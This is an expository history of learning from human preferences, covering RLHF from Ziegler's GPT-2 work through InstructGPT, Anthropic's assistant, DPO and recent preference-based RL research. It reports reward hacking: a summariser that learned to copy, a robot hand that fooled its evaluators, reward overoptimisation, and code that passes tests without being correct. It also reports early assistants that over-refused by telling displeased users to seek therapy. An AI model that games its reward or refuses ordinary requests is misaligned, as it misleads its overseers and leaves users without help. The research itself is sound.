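Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In two tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a happy or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it had to summarise news articles or Reddit posts.

The contractors saw four continuations or summaries at a time and picked the best, because reading the passage takes time and four options make better use of it than two. The reward model gives each whole text one score, and the formula extends the Bradley-Terry model to four options:

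P(person picks option 1) = e^(score 1) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + e^(score 3) + e^(score 4))

If the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first option has a probability of 7.39 / 13.83, or 0.53. The reward model starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a score, so it doesn't have to learn English from the contractors' choices.

The style tasks needed little feedback. When the model was fine-tuned on 5,000 choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 choices didn't improve the results. In the happiness task, people also preferred these continuations to those of a model trained using a classifier of positive and negative product reviews 77% of the time.

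The summarisation model was trained on 60,000 choices by labellers. They preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model had learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news, although it skipped greetings and other preamble. Taking the first three sentences of the text beat the model on both tasks.

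Ziegler's team had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. They also suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Given four summaries, two researchers picked the same one about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time. A reward model had again learned the evaluators' mistake, as with the robot hand in front of the camera.

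A programming error that reversed the sign of the reward caused a more alarming failure, because training then pushed the model toward text that people would rate lowest. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and by the time the researchers woke the next morning, the model was producing only that kind of text. The same error had reversed the penalty that normally keeps the text readable, so the output was fluent.

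### The penalty for drifting

That penalty is the main addition to the 2017 method. The 2017 agents began by moving at random, so there was no reason to keep them close to their starting behavior. A language model begins with a command of grammar and a great deal of knowledge, and training it on a flawed reward can destroy both. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write happy text without the penalty, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily!"

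Let x be the prompt and y the response. The reward model's score is r(x, y), ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives the response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives it. The model trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that training has raised the probability of a response from 0.02 to 0.2. The ratio is 10 and its logarithm is 2.30. With β = 0.1, the value used for news articles, the model loses 0.23 points of reward for that response. With β = 0.03, the value for Reddit posts, it loses 0.07. The average of the logarithm over the responses that the new model gives is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 if the two models are identical.

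One can work out which model would earn the most under this rule. The best probability for each response is proportional to

ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose there are only two possible responses. The original model gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1.

| β | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 0.90 | 0.10 |
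| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | less than 0.001 | more than 0.999 |

A strong penalty leaves the original model almost unchanged. As the penalty weakens, the reward model's scores determine nearly everything about the output, but a response that the original model would never give still has a probability of 0. The same formula later became the starting point for direct preference optimisation, a university method that doesn't use a separate reward model.

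Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's responses varied. It also keeps them similar to the reward model's training text, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. In the style tasks, it also helps define the goal, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The second reason makes the penalty a defence against reward hacking, though it doesn't seem to have come from safety research. Both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues credit it to Natasha Jaques and her co-authors. Jaques had used it in 2017 for a model with rewards based on music theory, and in 2019 for a dialogue system that learned from implicit signs of people's preferences.

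### Better labels

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the summariser, whose copying they blamed mainly on poor labels. Ziegler's team had collected judgements continuously while the model trained, which made bad labelling hard to catch in time. Stiennon's team instead alternated between collecting a large batch of comparisons and retraining the model. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other.

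The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The team trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters from the GPT-3 family. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, and people preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. It also summarised news articles well without any training on them.

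This is much stronger evidence than the first summarisation result, but it doesn't show that comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to pay people to spend as long writing good summaries for a model to imitate. The imitation model was instead trained on summaries that Reddit users had written under their own posts.

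The team also measured the effect of optimising too strongly for the reward. They trained several summarisers against one reward model, varying the penalty strength β, and asked people to judge the results. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the predicted scores kept rising while people's ratings fell, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less. Training on ROUGE caused the same problem sooner and at a lower level of quality.

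Christiano, who had taken over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, considered the method nearly ready for production after this project. Some of his colleagues began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that work, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, replaced him.

### InstructGPT

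Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report what came of Lowe's effort. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on web pages. A customer who typed an instruction might get back more instructions of the same kind, because that is how a web page could continue. The team changed this in three steps:

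1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some that the contractors wrote.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings.
3. The model trained on that reward, with the drift penalty, on 31,000 customer prompts.

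Ranking four responses gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts would yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same prompt are not independent, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the comparisons together. The team therefore processed all the comparisons from a prompt at once.

The resulting InstructGPT models had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smallest model's output to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They preferred the largest to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of this improvement came from the first step, as the model that had only imitated the contractors' responses ranked between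 GPT-3 and the finished model.

At first the training made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment tax" and removed most of them by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. They worried, as Christiano had in January 2017, that developers would not adopt a technique with a high tax. The added computation was small, with the final training of the largest model taking less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

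InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but much more than GPT-3 when prompted to be toxic. The team had told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

### Anthropic's assistant and ChatGPT

By then, Amodei, Brown and other former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained assistants with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Contractors chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They asked for help and picked the better reply in 118,000 comparisons, and tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one in another 44,000.

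Bai's team mostly let contractors decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, whereas the contractors in 2017 had applied a written description of a known goal. This lowered agreement between researchers and contractors, who made the same choice only about 63% of the time.

The two goals conflicted. Early assistants told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. A flat refusal is an easy way to be harmless, and because the contractors had always picked the worse reply to a provocation, the data contained few examples of very good replies. The reward model could also give high scores to confident mistakes. In one test about US elections, it scored a fluent answer with wrong figures well above an honest admission of ignorance.

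Bai and colleagues retrained the reward model and the assistant about once a week on conversations with the latest assistants. To test whether this helped, they trained one assistant on comparisons from only the earliest model and another on the same number of comparisons from all stages. People clearly preferred the second assistant. The 2017 paper had also found that labels collected only at the start of training were not enough.

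Their drift penalty was so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary. They used a weight of 0.001, and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely reached 0.1. A difference of 0.1 in the reward model's score raises the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply from 50% to 52.5%.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational model trained with RLHF, as a free website. This made RLHF, which the public had first seen in a video of a robot doing backflips, part of a mass-market product. People disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF and how much came from offering a chat that anyone could use.

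### Whom the laboratories cited

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues still named TAMER, Akrour, Wilson, Wirth and the academic survey, and called the 2017 paper their direct predecessor. A year later, Ziegler and colleagues wrote of "a long history" of learning reward models from people, but cited none of the researchers behind TAMER or PbRL. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues didn't cite Knox, Akrour or Fürnkranz either.

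The laboratories did cite university research on language. Ziegler and colleagues discuss work by Nguyen, Kreutzer, Gao and Böhm. Stiennon and colleagues write that they follow the work of Böhm's group and Ziegler's, and also cite Kreutzer, Lawrence, Nguyen and Gao. For reward modelling, they cite research on learning to rank, in which search engines learn from people's ratings and clicks which results to put first. Some of this work dates from 1989 and 1994.

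By 2022, papers were giving a shorter account of the method's origin. Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF was "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games", and cite the 2017 paper and the work by Ibarz. They still list Kreutzer, Lawrence and Böhm as related work. Bai and colleagues take their training procedure from Stiennon's team and compare their work mainly with InstructGPT and LaMDA, a Google dialogue model. Each laboratory cited its immediate predecessors, as researchers usually do, and at least two of the 2017 paper's authors worked on each of these five projects. A reader who followed the citations back from InstructGPT could easily stop at the 2017 paper.

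These bibliographies show that the laboratories knew of the university work on language, but not whether Kreutzer's or Gao's groups learned anything from the laboratories.

### The reasons they gave

Ibarz and colleagues open with the practical problem that many goals are hard to express as a reward. The four papers on language models give both near-term and long-term reasons for the work.

| | Near-term reasons | Long-term reasons |
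|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | fixing mistakes that imitation and formulas such as ROUGE leave in place | later oversight methods need people and AI to communicate in language |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | better summaries, and less reliance on crude measures such as clicks | mistakes by more capable systems may be subtle and dangerous |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | following customers' instructions, fewer made-up facts | methods that will also work on future systems |
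| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | a helpful assistant that is easier to deploy | new safety problems may appear as models become more powerful |

Concern about advanced AI motivated the work throughout the series, and product quality became a second motive towards the end. Nobody was selling the result in 2019, but in 2022 customers' prompts supplied much of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues argued that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

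The meaning of "alignment" had also broadened. Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it acts as its user intends, so GPT-3 is misaligned when it ignores an instruction. Under this definition, almost anything that makes a product more useful also makes it more aligned, so readers can infer little from the word about why somebody did the work. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems.

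The researchers' plans for their next work are better evidence. Leike, David Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind had set out one plan, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). People first train assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to help them judge harder ones. Someone who has no time to read a novel can't tell whether a summary is accurate, but could check it against chapter summaries from a model that people have already trained and tested. Christiano's team at OpenAI worked on tasks of this kind after the Reddit project, and Ouyang and colleagues cite its work on summarising books as a case that people find hard to evaluate directly. Like iterated amplification and debate, the plan can fail if the assistants all miss the same errors or mislead the people they are helping.

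The university groups show that someone who only wanted better text would also have chosen to learn from human judgements of it, so the move to language models is not by itself evidence of a safety motive. But Irving and Christiano chose language in 2017 partly because debate and amplification require it, when their only prototype had failed and they had no product to improve. Someone interested only in better summaries would have had little reason to plan for judges who could no longer evaluate the work without help.

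## University research after 2017

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) applied TAMER to Atari three months after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper. It replaced TAMER's weighted sum of features with a deep neural network, so that people could train an agent on screen images by approving or disapproving of its actions. Stone, who had co-developed TAMER, was one of the four authors, and the other three worked at the US Army Research Laboratory.

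### Fifteen minutes of bowling

Warnell and colleagues tested their method on the Atari game Bowling. At each step the network received the two latest screen images, or 51,200 numbers. A trainer gave only about 1,000 pieces of feedback in a session, far too few for the network to learn what the images showed. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of the network, the encoder, beforehand and without human feedback, on images from an agent that acted at random. The encoder learned to compress the images to 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct them. During the session, only a small network that took those 100 numbers as input learned from the trainer.

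The program also stores every response and retrains on a random sample of them every 10 time steps, more often than trainers responded (about once every 25 steps). Like the original TAMER, it spreads each response over recent actions, in this case those taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. The agent still takes the action with the highest predicted approval and looks only one step ahead.

Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes of training and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up bowling better than their trainers. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Standard deep RL algorithms do badly at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the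 score rarely changes.

Bowling is a favourable test for human feedback because a person can see at once that a ball is heading for the gutter, while the coded reward arrives only when the ball reaches the pins. The 15-minute figure also excludes the practice session and the training of the encoder, and Warnell and colleagues tested no other game.

The Deep TAMER paper cites the human-preferences preprint as similar work but notes two differences. The preprint's method runs a simulator in the background while the person compares clips, which may be impossible with a real robot. It also needs about 10 million steps of simulated experience during the interaction, and therefore powerful hardware, whereas Deep TAMER can run on a laptop. However, Deep TAMER requires the trainer to watch the agent live, which Christiano and colleagues had considered the main obstacle to scaling up.

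An internal Army award paid for the work, according to *Researchers develop new tools to train robots* (Conant, 2018), an article from the laboratory's public affairs office. The Army expected soldiers to work alongside robots in places new to both, for example on search and rescue missions, and wanted soldiers to be able to teach the robots quickly. Conant also mentions the danger of a robot driving off a cliff while learning by trial and error. Knox and Stone had given much the same reasons in 2008.

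### Fewer labels for simulated robots

The 2017 paper's method wastes experience because its RL algorithms, TRPO and A2C, learn only from the current policy's behaviour and then discard it. These algorithms cope well with a reward that changes during training. An algorithm that reuses old experience can become unstable, because the stored rewards come from outdated versions of the reward model. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), from the University of California, Berkeley, avoids this problem in a simple way. It keeps all of the agent's past experience and recalculates the rewards every time the reward model changes. It can then use soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that learns from old experience as well as new.

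PEBBLE's other main change is to let the agent explore before a person compares any clips. An untrained agent twitches at random, and a person learns little from comparing two clips of twitching. While exploring, the agent receives a substitute reward, the logarithm of the distance between its current state and one of the nearest states it has already visited. This reward is higher in unfamiliar states, so the first clips show more varied behaviour. Akrour and colleagues had given a bonus for new behaviour in 2011, but they used it throughout training.

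| Task | Comparisons | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Three walking and running robots | 400 to 1,400 | a program |
| Robot arm: closing a drawer, opening a window or door, pressing a button | 2,500 to 10,000 | a program |
| Robot arm: opening a drawer, sweeping an object into place | 25,000 to 50,000 | a program |
| Cart that swings up a pole | 50 | the researchers |
| Hopper backflip | 50 | the researchers |
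| Four-legged robot that waves a leg | 200 | the researchers |
| Two-legged robot that walks on both legs | 200 | the researchers |

With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched the performance of SAC with the coded reward on the walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer RL algorithm, PPO, and gave it up to 2,100 comparisons, but it performed worse than PPO with the coded reward. These results are averages of ten runs, so they are more reliable than the 2017 results from single runs with human feedback.

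The backflip took 50 comparisons instead of 900. Lee and colleagues gave the feedback and judged the result themselves, as OpenAI had, so nobody knows whether the two backflips were equally good. The last row of the table shows reward hacking. An agent trained on the coded reward got the highest possible score while walking on one leg, and it learned to use both legs from 200 human comparisons.

The robot arm task shows that the method was still far from practical use. A program made the 50,000 comparisons instantly and without mistakes. At the 2017 contractors' pace of three to five seconds per pair, they would have taken 42 to 69 hours of human work for this one task.

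### Simulated teachers with human faults

The field had no common tests, as Wirth and colleagues had complained in their survey. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, supplied a set of two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Testing every new algorithm on real people would have been too slow, so they wrote programs that judge clips by the coded reward but have some of people's faults:

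| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Stochastic | picks according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | declines to answer if neither clip earns much |
| Equal | calls a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | gives more weight to the end of a clip |

The myopic teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 once for every later step in the clip. In a 50-step clip, the first step therefore counts about 0.6% (0.9^49) as much as the last.

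Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and their rebuilt version of the 2017 method, using 500 to 2,000 comparisons for walking and 10,000 or 20,000 for the robot arm. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from teachers that gave correct answers, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Adding the 2017 paper's allowance for random answers helped only marginally. It corresponds to 5% wrong answers, half the mistaken teacher's actual rate. On the harder walking task, teachers that declared ties or skipped poor pairs produced better results than those that always picked a winner.

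Earlier tests with perfect simulated judges had therefore made the methods look more robust than they were. But B-Pref's simulated teachers are also based on a guess about how people judge. Each has only one kind of fault, and the teacher that makes mistakes is as likely to err on an obvious pair of clips as on a hard one. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies errors that depend on what the clips contain. Evaluators had made such errors when the robot hand in front of the camera fooled them, since they misjudged only the clips that used this trick.

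### What a guarantee promises

Experiments test a method on a few tasks, while theorists try to prove how badly it can do on any task of a given kind. They often measure this by regret. The regret for one attempt is the average return of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent used. If the best policy earns 10 on average and the agent's first three policies earn 4, 7 and 9, the regrets are 6, 3 and 1, for a total of 10. A regret guarantee sets an upper limit on the total after N attempts. If that limit grows more slowly than N, the average regret per attempt shrinks towards zero, so the agent eventually does nearly as well on average as the best policy.

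Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the first solid guarantee of this kind for PbRL to Dueling Posterior Sampling, which Ellen Novoseller and colleagues published in 2020. The program keeps two probability distributions, one over how the environment responds to actions and one over the person's rewards. It then repeats these steps:

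1. It draws two complete guesses, each consisting of an environment and a set of rewards.
2. It calculates the best policy for each guess.
3. It runs both policies and asks the person which attempt was better.
4. It updates the distributions.

While the program is uncertain, its two guesses differ, so the comparison is informative. As it becomes more certain, both guesses approach the truth and both policies approach the best one. Wilson and colleagues had also drawn two policies from a distribution in 2012, but they did not prove how fast their program would learn.

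The limit on total regret is proportional to

number of states × √(number of actions × steps per attempt × N)

apart from a factor that depends on the number of actions. A hundred times as many attempts raises this limit tenfold, so the average per attempt falls to a tenth. The result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as N grows without end. It doesn't tell anyone how many comparisons will be enough.

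Yichong Xu and colleagues answered that question, also in 2020. Their guarantee covers the number of comparisons a program needs to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number is

steps per attempt × (number of states)² × number of actions / ε²

For a grid with 25 squares, four actions, ten steps per attempt and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives 10 × 625 × 4 / 0.01, or 2.5 million comparisons. Akrour's and Wirth's programs had solved a 25-square grid with 25 to 30. The guarantee requires far more because it has to cover the hardest task of that size, and most test problems are much easier. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of comparisons grows. Halving ε or doubling the number of states quadruples it. An Atari screen has so many possible states that the guarantee has no practical use.

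Later results relaxed some of these conditions. In 2021 Aldo Pacchiano and colleagues derived limits that depend on the number of features describing an attempt rather than the number of states, provided that the program already knows how the environment works. In 2025 Akhil Agnihotri and colleagues proposed Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, which starts from stored comparisons, possibly made by a rater of doubtful competence, and then collects new ones. Their guarantee concerns simple regret, which measures only the final policy's shortfall. This suits a developer who releases a system only after training it, since poor attempts during training harm nobody.

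*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares preference feedback with outcome feedback, in which the learner sees one number for each whole attempt. A preference between two attempts contains less information than a number for each, but the paper proves the same guarantee for both kinds of feedback. The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

### Do people add up rewards?

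In the 2017 paper, the Bradley-Terry model adds up the rewards within each clip, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the partial return. It can be written as

P(person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum for clip 1 − sum for clip 2))

Knox and colleagues, who included Stone, think that people judge something else, namely how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best that was possible. Let V(s) be the return an agent would earn from state s onwards if it always acted as well as possible. In an environment without chance,

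regret of a clip = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

P(person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1))

This is the theorists' regret applied to a clip. It is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car speeds towards the wall and can no longer avoid a crash, but the clip ends before the impact. In clip B, a crash looks likely at first, but the car is only scraped. Suppose a crash loses 50 points and a scrape loses 1, and that a scrape was the best possible outcome for the car in clip B.

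| | Sum of rewards | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A, heading for a crash | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Clip B, escaping with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The partial return model predicts that a person will prefer clip A with probability 0.73, because nothing bad has happened in it yet. The regret model predicts a probability close to zero.

When chance affects outcomes, the regret formula has to separate good decisions from good luck. Knox and colleagues therefore compare V(s) at each step with the average return after the chosen action, regardless of what actually happened next. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. The researchers suspect that people can judge by either decisions or results, depending on how they are asked.

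The regret model resembles two earlier ideas. Wirth and colleagues had proposed correcting each attempt's score for its starting state, and the regret model also accounts for the final state. Knox had assumed since 2008 that TAMER's trainers consider an action's long-term effects when they approve of it. If people who compare clips do the same, a program that treats their choices as evidence about immediate reward misinterprets them, and its agent counts those effects twice, which TAMER was designed to avoid.

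#### A reward that is off by a constant

Knox and colleagues also proved that if people choose by regret and the program sees unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, it can recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They found several situations in which this fails when people choose by partial return.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step matters for any task that ends when the agent succeeds. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a door. If the program learns a reward of +1 per step instead of −1, every ten-step clip scores 20 points higher. The differences between clips of equal length stay the same, so the learned reward fits the comparisons equally well, but the robot now earns points for staying away from the door. The regret model predicts different choices for the two rewards, because walking to the door is the best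 behaviour under one and the worst under the other.

Researchers can avoid the problem by making every attempt equally long, and Knox and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the practice is common. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable endings from their tasks because the endings revealed information about the reward.

#### What 50 people preferred

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a small amount that depended on the road. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

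Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more. The regret model also predicted their choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the choice the person actually made, so even the regret model predicts individual choices poorly.

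The advantage was clearer when Knox and colleagues trained agents on the preferences. With fewer than about 100 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model usually performed slightly better. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

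The van task is small and has known rules, and the regret model needs both. Calculating regret requires the best possible return from every state, which depends on the reward the program is still learning. Knox and colleagues approximated that return by preparing a set of policies in advance, which is much harder to do for a robot with dozens of joints. The model also assumes that people recognise the best action, which is least likely on the difficult tasks that Christiano cared about.

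The dispute may matter little for ordinary chatbot training. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete replies to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. In a longer conversation or a task with many steps, a reply can leave the user in a better or worse position for what follows, so the models can disagree.

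### Direct preference optimisation

InstructGPT's developers had trained a reward model first and then used RL to train the language model on it. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and five co-authors at Stanford University showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one can skip both the separate reward model and the RL. Their method, known as DPO, follows from the formula for the best model under a drift penalty. As before, ρ is the original model, π the new one, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best model satisfies

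π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses to prompt x add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model, because there are far too many possible responses. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β × ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels out:

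r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = β × ln(π(y1|x) / ρ(y1|x)) − β × ln(π(y2|x) / ρ(y2|x))

If g is the right-hand side, then

P(person prefers y1) = 1 / (1 + e^−g)

The reward no longer appears, leaving only probabilities that the two language models can calculate. Training adjusts π to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, using the same loss, −ln P, that the 2017 paper used to fit its reward model.

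The earlier example of two responses shows that this works. The original model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards were 0 and 1, and with β = 1 the best model gave them probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. The logarithm of the ratio of the best model's probability to the original model's is −0.16 for the first response and 0.84 for the second. These values differ by 1, as do the rewards.

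Training starts from the original model, where both ratios are 1, so P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose a person prefers the second response and training shifts the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 1, P rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. With β = 0.1, the same shift raises P only to 0.52, so training will push the model further.

#### An old idea in a new form

Some of the earliest PbRL methods also learned a policy directly from preferences. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues included the policy in their formula for a person's answer, which used the distance between each clip and the policy's behaviour in a simulator. DPO replaces this distance with a change in probability. A language model can calculate the probability of any text, including text it didn't generate, so DPO needs no simulator.

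The older direct methods often needed many comparisons. According to Abdelkareem and colleagues, this is why some researchers instead learned a utility function, which extracts more information from each comparison. With DPO, every comparison adjusts the same network, so what it learns from one prompt can improve its responses to others.

Like RLHF, DPO assumes that people choose according to a hidden reward and the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption the Darmstadt group's 2011 classifiers did not need. Any model trained with DPO also implies a particular reward, given by the formula above.

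Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, usually between responses the model produced before training. It therefore lacks the fresh feedback that had helped both Christiano's and Bai's teams. Developers can collect new comparisons and repeat the training, but this makes the method less simple, and simplicity was part of its appeal.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

PbRL is still an active field, and much of its recent work addresses problems that the first groups left open. One is how to decide which steps of a clip deserve credit. Most methods fit the reward model to whole clips but train the agent on its predictions for single steps. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch makes the single-step rewards unreliable. They instead improve the policy with an estimate of how much better a whole clip is than expected, and report better results than existing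 methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Gerhard Neumann, a co-author, also worked on the 2016 Darmstadt method and the 2017 survey.

Other research aims to save human time. *UBP2* (2026) has the agent explore in ways that make a limited number of queries more informative. *OPRIDE* (2026) deals with offline learning, in which the program cannot try out new behaviour but can choose which recordings from a fixed collection to ask about. *PrefO2O* (2026) tries to transfer what a program has learned from such recordings about preferences to an agent that then acts in its environment.

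These methods have the same core as the 2017 paper. *UBP2*, *OPRIDE* and *PrefO2O* all use the Bradley-Terry model, although *OPRIDE* fits a score for whole attempts to simplify the theory. Academic researchers have adopted the AI companies' version of an idea that came from their own field. *SP3O* (2026) still traces PbRL to Akrour, Wilson and Wirth, but notes that many methods from before 2017 can't be used on many modern problems because they rely on restrictive assumptions, such as a short list of possible actions or a known model of the environment.

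PbRL has become hard to separate from language-model research. *B-Pref* counted OpenAI's summarisation work as PbRL, and Abdelkareem and colleagues treat summarisation as one of the field's applications. Knox and colleagues describe learning from clips as a type of RLHF and open their paper by discussing how reward functions align with people's interests. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the risk of injury and death, a paper that had not been published when Knox wrote about TAMER in 2008. *SP3O* applies one method to both simulated robots and language models. Like DPO, it learns from preferences without a reward model, but the preferences can be about parts of an attempt.

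The two lines of research have not fully merged because their problems still differ. A robotics researcher has to explore an environment, divide credit among many movements and handle clips that start in different states. A researcher comparing two replies to the same prompt starts with a capable model and can ignore most of these difficulties. The problems become more alike when a language model carries out a long task, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

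### Judges other than people

Much of this research uses a substitute for human comparisons. The simplest is a program that compares behaviors by their coded reward, as in most of PEBBLE's experiments. Such a program is useful for testing an algorithm, but it can't teach an agent a task that has no coded reward.

Other substitutes produce more training data from a small number of human answers. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a method that uses the reward model to label new pairs and keeps only the high-confidence labels. It also cuts labelled clips into shorter pieces, assuming that the person's preference still holds for them. However, if the reward model is wrong with high confidence, training on its own labels will reinforce the mistake.

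A third option is to get preference labels from another AI model. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, looks at scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts and either compares two or ranks several at once. For rankings, the researchers use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. If three scenes score 2, 1 and 0, the probability that the first ranks first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67. The probability that the second then beats the third is 0.73, so the probability of the whole ranking is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49.

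A model used as the judge can label far more pairs than a contractor, and without fatigue, but it may not see any more than the contractor does. From the same camera angle, it could also mistake the robot hand's position for a successful grasp, and it would repeat the error in every label. Someone still has to check its judgements against a person's.

Language-model developers have also replaced some human comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, a language model compares responses for harmlessness according to written principles, while people still compare them for helpfulness. For mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the judge by checking the final answer or running the code. Developers are then coding the reward by hand again, which brings back the risk that PbRL was meant to avoid. For example, a model can learn to pass the tests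 without writing correct code.

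## How RLHF came to be credited to AI safety, and whether it would have come anyway

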